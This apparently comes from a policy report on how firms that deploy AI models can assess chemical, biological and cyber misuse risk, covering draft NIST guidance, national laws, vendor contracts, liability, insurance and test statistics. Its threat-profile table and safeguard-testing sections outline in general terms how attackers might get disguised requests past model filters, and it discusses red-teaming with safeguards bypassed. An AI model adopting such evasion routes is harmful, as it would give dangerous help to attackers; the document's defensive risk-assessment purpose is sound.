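The main American document on deliberate misuse is NIST AI 800-1, a draft on dual-use foundation models from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says that after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, the institute's second draft added material for other companies in the supply chain and appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

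The draft sets seven objectives:

1. Identify how malicious people might misuse the model, and estimate how likely and how harmful each kind of misuse would be.
2. Plan which safeguards each dangerous capability would need, and allow enough time and money for them.
3. Protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, if its misuse would be serious enough to justify this.
4. Measure the model's dangerous capabilities, and have a red team try to get past its safeguards.
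5. Mitigate the risk before deployment, and decide whether to deploy according to how well the safeguards work.
6. Monitor the model for misuse after deployment and respond to what turns up.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

The advice to deployers is one short paragraph, which also covers firms that adapt models or build applications. It says a product may inherit misuse risks from the model inside it. The firm can start from the information the original developer shares, and should then review all seven objectives if necessary, paying particular attention to the fifth and sixth.

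This is a sensible division of work. The laboratory start-up can't protect weights it doesn't hold and would struggle to measure a model's knowledge of virology, but it can add a filter before launch and look for suspicious accounts afterwards. The weakness is that a firm that gets nothing useful from the maker must go back to the first and fourth objectives, which need the most expertise. The draft says that some model developers lack the specialists to assess chemical or biological risk, and the average deployer is surely less able to do so.

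This draft guidance is voluntary, so a firm does not break the law merely by not following it. The draft describes its practices as suggestions, allows alternatives and states that following the practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model.

NIST released the draft on 15 January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March. On 20 January, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden-era order that had asked for such guidelines. In June 2025 the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As of December 2026, NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and there is no sign that the draft has been formally replaced or withdrawn. A deployer can still use the draft as a checklist, but should compare its technical claims with newer evidence, because it predates most of the models that firms now deploy.

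### Federal action and the fight over state laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Most of the argument in Washington has been about pre-emption, or whether a federal rule should override state laws.

Federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far failed or remain unfinished. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some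 state laws conflict with federal rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. A firm should therefore treat the state laws as valid unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier House draft would have limited its pre-emption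 of state laws to three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (June 2026).

The bill may change considerably. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and later that month Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that state governors want to leave national and international risks to the federal government and have states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee.

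The outcome matters less to deployers than the publicity suggests, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave states free to regulate deployers and users. A state could still require the hosting company to screen for misuse, though none of the three frontier laws does. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 put duties on deployers, but these concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026 the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires notices.

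### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates the firm that offers the service, whether or not it trained the model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API. They exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public. The Measures would therefore apply to the hosting company but not to the bank's internal assistant.

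A provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must act, for example by warning the user or suspending the account, and must keep records and report to the authorities. The sixth objective in the American draft is similar but not mandatory. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before launch. A firm that only calls an already filed model through an API can usually complete a simpler local registration.

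The Chinese assessment is mainly about prohibited speech. TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, called for providers to build a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse. They then had to test the model on a random sample of at least 300 and achieve a refusal rate of at least 95%. The document also included an instruction to watch for use of their models to write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no comparable pass mark. A firm could therefore score well on the test and still know little about whether its product would help someone make a toxin. The Chinese example nevertheless shows that a government can require a service firm to test its product even when another company made the model.

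South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products or services on it. Both may have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and both have duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and lending. As in the EU, these sensitive uses have little to do with weapons.

Under South Korea's AI act, the duty closest to a misuse assessment is to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor for safety incidents. It applies only to the most advanced systems, whose training took at least 10^26 operations. The act's definition of an AI business seems broad enough to include a firm that builds on such a model, though the duty makes most sense for the company that trained it. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so firms have had little chance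 to learn how strictly it interprets the act.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. The government's AI Security Institute tests leading models for chemical, biological and cyber dangers by agreement with their makers, but it cannot require deployers to carry out assessments. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in their fields. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services, and services on which users share content, to assess the risk of illegal content, including terrorist material. As enacted, the Act covers a chatbot only if it has search features or lets users share content.

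The Computer Misuse Act 1990, an older British law, matters more to the security firm. It makes it a crime to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking offences. If the firm began selling its agent to others, it would have a strong reason to refuse a buyer it suspected. But because the offence depends on what the supplier believes, the act gives a firm little reason to investigate buyers it knows nothing about.

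## Duties that come from contracts, liability and insurance

Almost every firm that uses a closed model has promised its supplier not to let the model be used for weapons or illegal hacking, usually by accepting standard terms online. The promise covers the firm's users as well as its staff, and the firm may have to pay if they break it. These contracts rarely require the firm to assess the risk of misuse beforehand. Someone injured in an attack might also sue the firm, though the claim would be hard to win, and the firm's insurance may not cover it.

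### What the makers of closed models require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its models to design, produce, acquire or deploy chemical or biological weapons, or to make an agent more lethal or transmissible. It also forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter but also ban weapons development and "malicious or abusive cyber activity".

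Both companies extend these bans to their customers' customers. Suppose the laboratory start-up from the earlier examples builds its assistant on Claude. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the start-up is responsible for all activity under its account, and its users must also follow the usage policy. If Anthropic asks, the start-up must help verify its identity and its use of the model. An earlier contract for customers on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024) was less strict and required only "reasonable efforts" to keep their users within the rules.

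OpenAI had similar terms in its services agreement of May 2025. The customer promised not to "permit" end users to break OpenAI's policies, and accepted responsibility for whatever they did through its application. (ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current agreement to 1 January 2026, so a firm should check these clauses in its own contract.)

The terms leave the customer to decide how to control its users. The start-up could check that every buyer is a real laboratory, or it could just copy the ban into its own terms. Either way, it complies as long as no user breaks the ban.

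Anthropic comes closest to requiring an assessment when a model controls equipment. If the start-up connected its assistant to a machine that dispenses hazardous chemicals without human approval, Anthropic says it "should assess" what could go wrong, how many people this could affect and whether someone could manipulate the model. The start-up must also have a qualified person who can stop the machine, and safety limits that the model can't override. These rules are mainly about accidents, although the part on manipulation could cover some deliberate misuse.

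The contracts can also restrict safety assessments. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic bans deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output unless it has authorised them. A start-up that hires a red team to test whether its assistant will help with a toxin should therefore get written permission first, because it could otherwise lose its account.

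### Suspension and indemnities

A model maker can act on suspicion, and much faster than a regulator. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that any of the customer's users is breaking the policy, without owing compensation for the customer's lost business. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could ask a customer to suspend an offending user, suspend the user itself if the customer was slow to act, and cut off a customer that broke the rules. A start-up with one product and one supplier might not survive a long suspension, so it has good reason to find an offending user before the maker does.

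The other sanction is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. If a third party sues Anthropic because one of the start-up's users broke the usage policy, the start-up must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic indemnifies the start-up in return, but only against claims that its service infringes intellectual property.

The amounts each side could owe are also unequal. Suppose the start-up paid Anthropic $200,000 over the past year. If Anthropic breaks the contract, the start-up can generally recover no more than that amount. But the cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so if someone harmed by one of the start-up's users wins $50 million from Anthropic, the start-up owes Anthropic $50 million. The start-up owes less to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract, violation of law or wilful misconduct.

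The indemnity in OpenAI's 2025 terms was broader still. It required customers to cover any third-party claim related to their applications, even if nobody had broken a policy. OpenAI removed the customer indemnity from its April 2026 terms for American government buyers, but this is weak evidence about its terms for private firms, because federal agencies generally can't lawfully make open-ended promises to pay.

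Makers also use their own indemnities to encourage safeguards. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the company's indemnity against copyright and similar claims if the customer or its users disabled or ignored the safety features OpenAI provided. The incentive is modest, and the indemnity is unrelated to weapons.

### Trusted access programmes

The bans cause trouble for firms whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The security firm needs a model that will find and exploit weaknesses, which a maker's safeguards are meant to prevent. Trusted access programmes deal with this by relaxing some safeguards for customers the maker has vetted.

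OpenAI began its cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now takes applications under the name Daybreak. Applicants describe their organisation and planned work, and submit identity documents and basic company details for checking. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

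The terms that OpenAI used in August 2026 gave an approved customer several duties:

- It could give access only to its own staff who needed it, and only for authorised defensive work.
- It had to report any suspected misuse immediately.
- It had to accept that OpenAI could suspend it at its sole discretion, without a refund.
- It had to cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of its credentials, with no limit on the amount.

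Some business customers arrange for OpenAI not to retain their requests and answers. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that approval for the programme does not include this arrangement, so a security firm should expect OpenAI to hold records of its work and should tell the clients whose systems it tests.

OpenAI bars an approved firm from reselling its access, embedding it in a product or letting outside customers use it, although the August terms allowed exceptions with OpenAI's written consent. The security firm's testers may run the agent against a client's network if the client has explicitly authorised it, but the firm may not sell the client a copy of the agent that uses the same access. The firm must also keep this work in a separate workspace from anything that serves customers.

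These conditions specify who may use the dangerous capability and against which targets, which the usage policies leave open. They also create a gap in the market, because companies that sell security tools can't build the most capable version of the model into their products.

Programmes for biology are newer. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for access to advanced capabilities. It also said that Anthropic's leading model, Fable, redirects most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer. The laboratory start-up may therefore get weaker answers than it thinks it is paying for, unless Anthropic accepts it into the Life Sciences Verification Program.

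Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that such programmes can "piggyback" on the protocols drug companies already have for handling dangerous material. That makes sense for a large drug company with its own biosafety staff, but is much less useful for a start-up that sells to hundreds of small laboratories, each with its own protocols or none. The AI's maker would have to trust the start-up to check them.

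### Open-weight licences

The hosting company may have no such contract. Many makers publish open-weight models under general software licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These two licences have no terms about weapons. They allow almost any use, offer no warranty and disclaim the author's liability as far as the law allows.

Some makers write their own licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 incorporates a usage policy that forbids work on weapons and malicious code, and it requires the user to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims. These terms resemble those in Anthropic's contract, but Meta can't monitor the hosting company or cut off its access to the model, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way and then go to court.

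A model card, the document that describes a model to its users, may also assign responsibility to deployers. ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* reports that Mistral's card for its Medium 3.5 model gives deployers "primary responsibility" for safety controls suited to their use. ConductAtlas warns that it paraphrased and partly inferred the wording, so a deployer should read the card itself before relying on this. A statement in a card is not the same as an enforceable promise by the deployer, but it may matter more as evidence, because a firm that received such a warning would struggle to argue later that it thought the maker was dealing with misuse.

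### Suing a deployer for someone else's attack

Disclaimers between the maker and the deployer don't normally bind the victim of an attack, who never agreed to them. In the United States, the United Kingdom and other common-law countries, the victim's most likely claim against the deployer is negligence. The victim would have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

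A duty of care is hard to establish because the law doesn't usually make one person responsible for another's crime. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people harmed by the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies linked to the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that the manufacturer had no duty to protect the victims from the bombers and that the bombers' unforeseeable crime broke the chain of causation.

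Courts are more willing to find a duty when the crime is the danger the defendant was supposed to guard against. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a federal court in New York let claims against airlines proceed, partly because hijacking was a foreseeable danger that passenger screening was meant to prevent.

The bank's office assistant looks more like the fertiliser. The laboratory start-up is harder to place because it sells help with biology, the danger is well known, and it can decide who gets access. If it promises to vet its customers and does so badly, a claimant could argue that it took on a duty to protect the public. This creates an awkward incentive to promise less, although a firm that makes no checks would look careless if a court did find a duty.

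To prove causation, the claimant must normally show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm, without the deployer's failure. This raises the same issue as marginal risk, because the claim probably fails if the attacker could have got the same answer elsewhere. The claim is stronger if the logs show that the assistant solved a problem the attacker had been stuck on for months.

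Responsibility is also hard to divide among firms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that the AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the project's purpose, and the laboratory controls the experiment. An infection can cross borders, so it may be unclear which country's courts should hear the case.

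Recent lawsuits give little guidance on deployers' liability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes several against companies that run their own chatbots, including two over suicides. The most relevant is British Columbia's case against OpenAI, which alleges that the company failed to tell the police about threats made on its platform before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. If that argument succeeds, a deployer that monitors its users would have to consider carefully how to respond to alarming activity. No court seems to have held a deployer liable yet for a user's chemical, biological or cyber attack.

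A written assessment could help either side in a lawsuit. For example, the hosting company's tests might show that some disguised requests for help with nerve agents get through its filter. The assessment is evidence of reasonable care if the company then improves the filter and records why it accepted the remaining risk, but it proves the company knew about the problem if the company does nothing. A voluntary audit under California's SB 813 could also be used as evidence for or against the company.

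Avoiding a misuse assessment is a poor way for a firm like the start-up to limit its liability, although some lawyers will think it safer. Negligence depends on what a reasonable firm would have foreseen as well as on what this one knew, and AI makers' policies and government guidance already warn about biological misuse. Having lawyers commission the assessment may keep some communications confidential, but it doesn't hide the underlying facts, and it can keep the findings from the engineers who need them.

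### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was negligent.

The directive expressly counts software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. The laboratory start-up would therefore be the manufacturer of its assistant, and the model's maker could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. A firm that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too, with no threshold based on computing power. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but the exemption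 doesn't protect the hosting company if it builds such software into a commercial service. The bank only uses its assistant, so it is not a manufacturer.

A manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a hacker exploits a security hole in a product and injures its owner, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. The manufacturer's liability is less clear when the product works as intended and a criminal uses it to hurt someone else. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody calls a kitchen knife defective because a murderer used it. But a claimant might argue that the public is entitled to expect a biology assistant to refuse obvious requests for help with a weapon. The rules are too new for any court to have decided this.

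The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes at all. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital couldn't recover its business losses from a ransomware attack under the directive, though a patient injured by the attack might be able to claim.

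The new rules on evidence may matter most for assessments. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Claims based on fault stay under national law, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

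### What insurers cover

The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that insurers can encourage precautions through their premiums and conditions. A cyber insurer that asks about access controls before quoting a price could also ask whether a firm vets the users of its AI product.

Insurers have been working to keep AI out of their ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for directors' and professional liability cover. Many policies already exclude terrorism, war or biological and chemical weapons. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

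Munich Re insures companies against AI models that perform worse than promised, and Armilla, through insurers at Lloyd's, offers cover for losses from AI errors. But a model that gives an attacker useful help may be performing very well, so a firm should ask whether such a policy covers deliberate misuse by a customer.

Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that a firm took on only by contract, such as the indemnities that model makers require. The start-up's insurer might therefore defend it against a victim's lawsuit but not pay the $50 million it owes Anthropic. A firm should show its broker the indemnity clause before signing.

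### How much contracts achieve

Contracts bind some firms that statutes don't cover. Their bans on misuse apply regardless of the customer's sector or how much computation went into training the model, and they bind the laboratory start-up even if the EU's exemption for scientific research covers its product. Model makers can also revise their contracts quickly. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on 21 October 2026 and began applying them 30 days later, whereas the EU took years to agree on the AI Act.

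But signing an indemnity doesn't give a start-up the expertise of a virologist. The makers wrote these terms, and they have assigned much of the cost of misuse to customers who know less about the models than the makers do. An indemnity is also worth only what the firm can pay. Either a $5 million or a $50 million claim would bankrupt a ten-person company, so the larger figure gives it no further reason to take care.

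Contracts probably reduce risk most where the maker still runs the model and uses its powers to check a customer's identity, limit a capability to approved staff or cut off an account. But a maker may hesitate to use these powers against a large customer, and the public has no right under the contract to make it act.

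## Planning an assessment: what to ask the model's maker and how far to go

The model's maker has usually tested the model before selling it, so a deployer rarely starts from nothing. The deployer needs to find out what those tests covered, work out what it has changed since, and decide whether the difference could matter to an attacker. This may take the bank an afternoon but could take the laboratory start-up weeks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance describes most of the steps, though a deployer has to adapt them.

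### Collecting the maker's evidence

The most useful source is usually the system card, a document in which a maker describes a model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The deployer should read it with specific questions in mind and put any that remain to the maker:

- Which version of the model did the maker test, and is the deployer buying that version?
- Which chemical, biological and cyber tasks did the tests include?
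- What tools did the model have, how many attempts did it get, and were its safeguards on or off?
- What did the maker compare the results with: a person using a search engine, an expert or an earlier model?
- Which safeguards apply to the deployer's type of account, and what weaknesses does the maker know about?
- What does the maker expect its customers to do about misuse?

The question about tools and attempts is easy to overlook, but both can raise a model's score considerably. Customers can fairly ask about their own duties, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises makers to publish the steps that firms building on their models should take.

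The answers are likely to be incomplete. GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, found in its October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that makers of the most capable models use different methods, baselines and reporting formats to assess biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. Suppose one maker reports that its model outscored most virologists on a written test, and another reports that novices planned an experiment 30% faster with its model than with a search engine. The start-up can't use these figures to choose the safer model, because they don't show which one would help an attacker more.

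GovAI also found that makers have mostly evaluated the standard version of a model and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes. If the start-up joins such a programme, the published results may describe a safer product than the one it receives. Outsiders also see little of how makers monitor and respond to biological risks, so the start-up shouldn't assume that the maker will catch a suspicious user. GovAI was concerned with what the EU's AI Office can learn from makers, and an ordinary customer presumably learns less.

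Deployers should treat claims about safeguards with the same caution. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. If a maker claims that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, the deployer should ask who wrote the test requests and how hard they tried to disguise them.

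Some makers publish very little. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU's code doesn't require makers to publish even a summary of the safety report for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". A deployer in the EU has only a limited legal right to documentation, as explained earlier, but it can point to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers misuse. Makers that signed it recognise that it is important to cooperate with firms that modify or integrate their models, and accept that this may involve agreements to share information about risk. This is a general principle and doesn't promise anything to a particular customer, but it makes the deployer's request harder to dismiss.

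The hosting company may have nobody to ask about its open-weight model, leaving it with the model card and whatever outside researchers have published. It should record each unanswered question as unknown, because a maker's silence about chemical weapons could mean that the model did badly on the tests, did well, or was never tested.

### Listing what the deployer has changed

The deployer then compares its product with the system the maker tested. It should list any further training, the standing instructions, the tools and data sources, and the time or number of attempts the model gets for each task. It should also list the safeguards it has added or lost, and who can use the product. Access matters, even though it doesn't change what the model can do, because the maker may have judged a risk acceptable on the assumption that only vetted companies would use the model.

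The bank's list is almost empty. The start-up's list contains its search of scientific papers and databases. Some evidence suggests that such additions matter in biology. The U.S. AI Safety Institute reports that in pilot studies with its British counterpart, models did better on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences when they could run code and use standard biology software.

The start-up should ask whether the maker's assessment already accounts for a search tool. Signatories to the EU's code accept that their assessments should include the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Literature search is an obvious addition, so a careful maker will have tested something like it. A link to a customer's private database of experimental results is much harder to foresee, and the start-up is the only firm in the chain that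 knows about it.

### Writing threat profiles

A list of changes doesn't show whether any of them would help an attacker. For that the deployer needs threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the product, for what task, by what route and with what harm. One plausible profile for each of the four example firms might look like this:

| Firm | Actor | Task | Route | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
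| Bank | A dishonest employee | Write convincing fraudulent emails | Ordinary use of the office assistant | Customers lose money |
| Laboratory start-up | A lone person with some training in biology | Find out why an attempt to make a toxin failed | A false research affiliation, then questions that look like routine troubleshooting | Several people are poisoned |
| Hosting company | A small group with little scientific knowledge | Plan the production of a chemical weapon | Anonymous sign-up and disguised requests | Many casualties in a crowded place |
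| Security firm | A criminal with a tester's stolen password | Break into a hospital's network | The agent's own tools, aimed at a target that never agreed to a test | Delayed treatment and a ransom demand |

A threat profile should be specific enough for the firm to decide what to test and which customers to check. "Terrorists might use our product" is too vague for that. The actor's abilities matter most. For chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes between states, organised violent groups with some money, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. A troubleshooting assistant may help someone working alone a lot but add little for a state that employs its own scientists.

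Cyber attackers differ mainly in motive and sophistication. A criminal gang that wants ransoms and a government that wants to spy might use the same ability to find software vulnerabilities, but they need separate profiles because their targets and the harm they cause differ.

The firm can find the tasks by asking what currently stops each actor. The institute describes three kinds of barrier. Technical barriers include practical laboratory skills that people rarely write down. Operational barriers include the need for money and equipment, and suppliers who screen their customers. Motivational barriers are easy to forget. Someone may never try because the project looks impossible or would mean recruiting accomplices. An assistant that makes a complicated process look manageable could weaken that barrier even if its technical advice is mediocre.

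Past attacks and published case studies are a better basis for profiles than imagination. Cybersecurity has public catalogues of attackers' techniques, which the security firm will already know. The start-up has less to draw on, because there have been few chemical and biological attacks and governments keep some of the details secret. It could ask the model's maker which general categories of actor and scenario it uses. The maker will probably keep the detailed versions to itself, and the start-up should be equally careful with its own, because a precise account of how its product could help someone make a toxin would be useful to anyone trying to do so.

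### Severity, counterfactual effect and barriers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests judging each chemical or biological scenario on three factors, which also work reasonably well for cyberattacks:

- Severity: how much harm would follow if the attacker succeeded. An agent that spreads from person to person is much worse than one that affects only those exposed to it.
- Counterfactual effect: the marginal risk, judged for this particular attacker.
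- Likelihood of removing a barrier: how probable it is that the product gets the attacker past something that would otherwise have stopped them. This matters less if another barrier, such as a lack of equipment, would still stop them.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, so a deployer should write down two baselines. Comparing the product with the maker's ordinary chatbot shows the risk the deployer has added. Comparing it with textbooks and a search engine shows the risk the public faces from the model and product together.

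The institute also shows how a firm might estimate the added harm from common cyberattacks. Suppose a model takes over a task that fills 20% of an attacker's working time. The attacker can now do 100 hours of work in 80, and so carry out 25% more attacks (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If attacks of this kind cost their victims $40 million a year (an invented figure) and every such attacker had the model, the added harm would be about $10 million a year. The harm could be lower, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because quicker attacks may attract new attackers. The security firm's own share would be much smaller, since only a thief or a dishonest employee could misuse its agent.

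For rare catastrophes, the equivalent calculation multiplies the harm by the increase in its probability, but the start-up would have to invent that probability. Rating each factor low, medium or high, with a sentence of reasons and a note of the firm's confidence, would be more honest and probably just as useful. In the start-up's profile, severity is moderate and the counterfactual effect could be large, because a lone actor has no experienced colleague to ask. The start-up doesn't know how likely its assistant is to solve the problem. Testing could help with that, so this is the profile to spend money on.

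### Choosing how far to go

Relying on the maker's tests takes the least work. This is reasonable if the maker tested the same version of the model on the tasks in the threat profiles and the deployer hasn't added relevant abilities, weakened a safeguard or let in a riskier group of users. The bank meets these conditions and can stop after a page of notes. Similarly, the EU's code doesn't require makers to repeat an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

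A firm that has changed something relevant can compare its product with a reference model, an already deployed model whose risks are better understood. The U.S. AI Safety Institute considers this especially valuable for organisations with limited resources. The best reference is one that many people use and researchers have studied closely, ideally in experiments with real users. The hosting company can conveniently use the original open-weight model. If its fine-tuned version does no better on relevant tasks, the fine-tuning has probably added no dangerous ability, and the company can concentrate on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. But the comparison only shows that the new version is no worse than the original, so if nobody has assessed the original, the company still doesn't know how dangerous either is.

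A model's maker may also have relied on a comparison with another model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a maker can avoid an independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, partly on the basis of comparable test scores. A deployer that compares its product with a model that avoided evaluation this way should find out which model was tested in depth.

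New tests are necessary when the product may do something for an attacker that no well-studied system does, or when a comparison leaves a severe scenario unresolved. The institute reserves detailed chemical and biological threat profiles mainly for models that may advance what malicious actors can do, and thinks simpler methods are usually enough for the rest. Most deployers will never have a product that may advance attackers' abilities. The exceptions are firms that connect a leading model to specialised tools. The start-up could become one if it added software for designing proteins, and the security firm could be one because it is trying to build the best hacking agent it can.

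Even then, a firm should begin with cheap automated tests and pay for harder ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. If a system fails at tasks much easier than the attack, despite a serious effort to get the best out of it, it probably can't help with the attack either. Unfortunately, this shortcut works less and less well in biology. The institute noted in January 2025 that leading models already matched human experts on many of the easier tasks, so a product built on such a model will usually pass them and the firm will have learned little. (The next section describes the harder tests and the experts they require.)

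A small firm that can't afford those tests can limit the product instead, for example by removing the tool that caused the concern or selling only to institutions it can verify. This is a legitimate way to finish an assessment. If the start-up decides not to offer a protein-design tool, it doesn't need to know exactly how much the tool would help an attacker.

### Comparing the laboratory assistant with a reference model

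Suppose the start-up wants to know whether its assistant could help an amateur with difficult laboratory work. It picks a reference model that gave novices uplift in a laboratory study, meaning they did better with the model than without it. It then gives both systems 200 questions on laboratory troubleshooting. All the numbers here are invented. The assistant gets 90 right (45%) and the reference model gets 104 right (52%).

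The start-up would like to conclude that its assistant is less capable than the reference and therefore safer. But another 200 questions would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much the gap between the scores would typically vary for this reason:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The 7-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers conventionally want 1.96 (the "5% level") before they treat a difference as more than chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17 points worse than the reference to 3 points better, so the start-up has not shown that its assistant is safer.

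The test was too small to settle the question. If the true gap is 7 points, a test with 200 questions per system has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the start-up would need about 800 questions per system:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.52 × 0.48) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 800.

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both systems answer the same questions, the start-up can compare them more precisely by counting only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Unrelated answers would differ on about 100 of the 200 questions. If the two systems differed on only 50, the same 7-point gap would be about 2 standard errors, which is just enough. The start-up must choose its method before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever method clears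 its product.

Firms often skip this arithmetic. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) warns that common ways of reporting test results can fail to measure uncertainty accurately. NIST tested a more elaborate statistical method on 22 leading models and three sets of questions. It estimated uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods and showed which questions were hard. A start-up could use this method if it has a statistician. Otherwise, it should at least publish the number of questions next to the score.

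A clear gap still wouldn't prove that the assistant is safe. The reference model scores 52% and gives uplift, but nobody knows whether uplift stops at 45%, 30% or some other score. It would help to add a second reference model that researchers have found to give novices little or no help. The start-up would then have to show that its assistant is not meaningfully better than this weaker model. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test misses most differences. If both systems truly score 45%, ruling out a 5-point advantage for the assistant would take about 1,200 questions per system (with a one-sided test at the 5% level and the same 80% chance of success).

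Refusals can also distort the result. Suppose the assistant refused 30 of the 200 questions, which the start-up marked as wrong, and answered 90 of the other 170 correctly. It would score 45% overall but 53% on the questions it answered, about the same as the reference. The low overall score would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability, and an attacker who got round them might have a system as capable as the reference. The start-up should therefore report refusals separately. It may need the maker's permission to test the assistant with its safeguards bypassed, since the usual contracts forbid customers to do this.

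The start-up must also mark both systems' answers in the same way. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, requires this but allows more flexibility in how evaluators put the questions. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so to learn what each can do, evaluators should give each a prompt that brings out its best performance. The reference model should also have the tools it had in the laboratory study, because otherwise its score won't correspond to the uplift that researchers measured. If the questions are public, the start-up's assistant may find the answers with its search tool.

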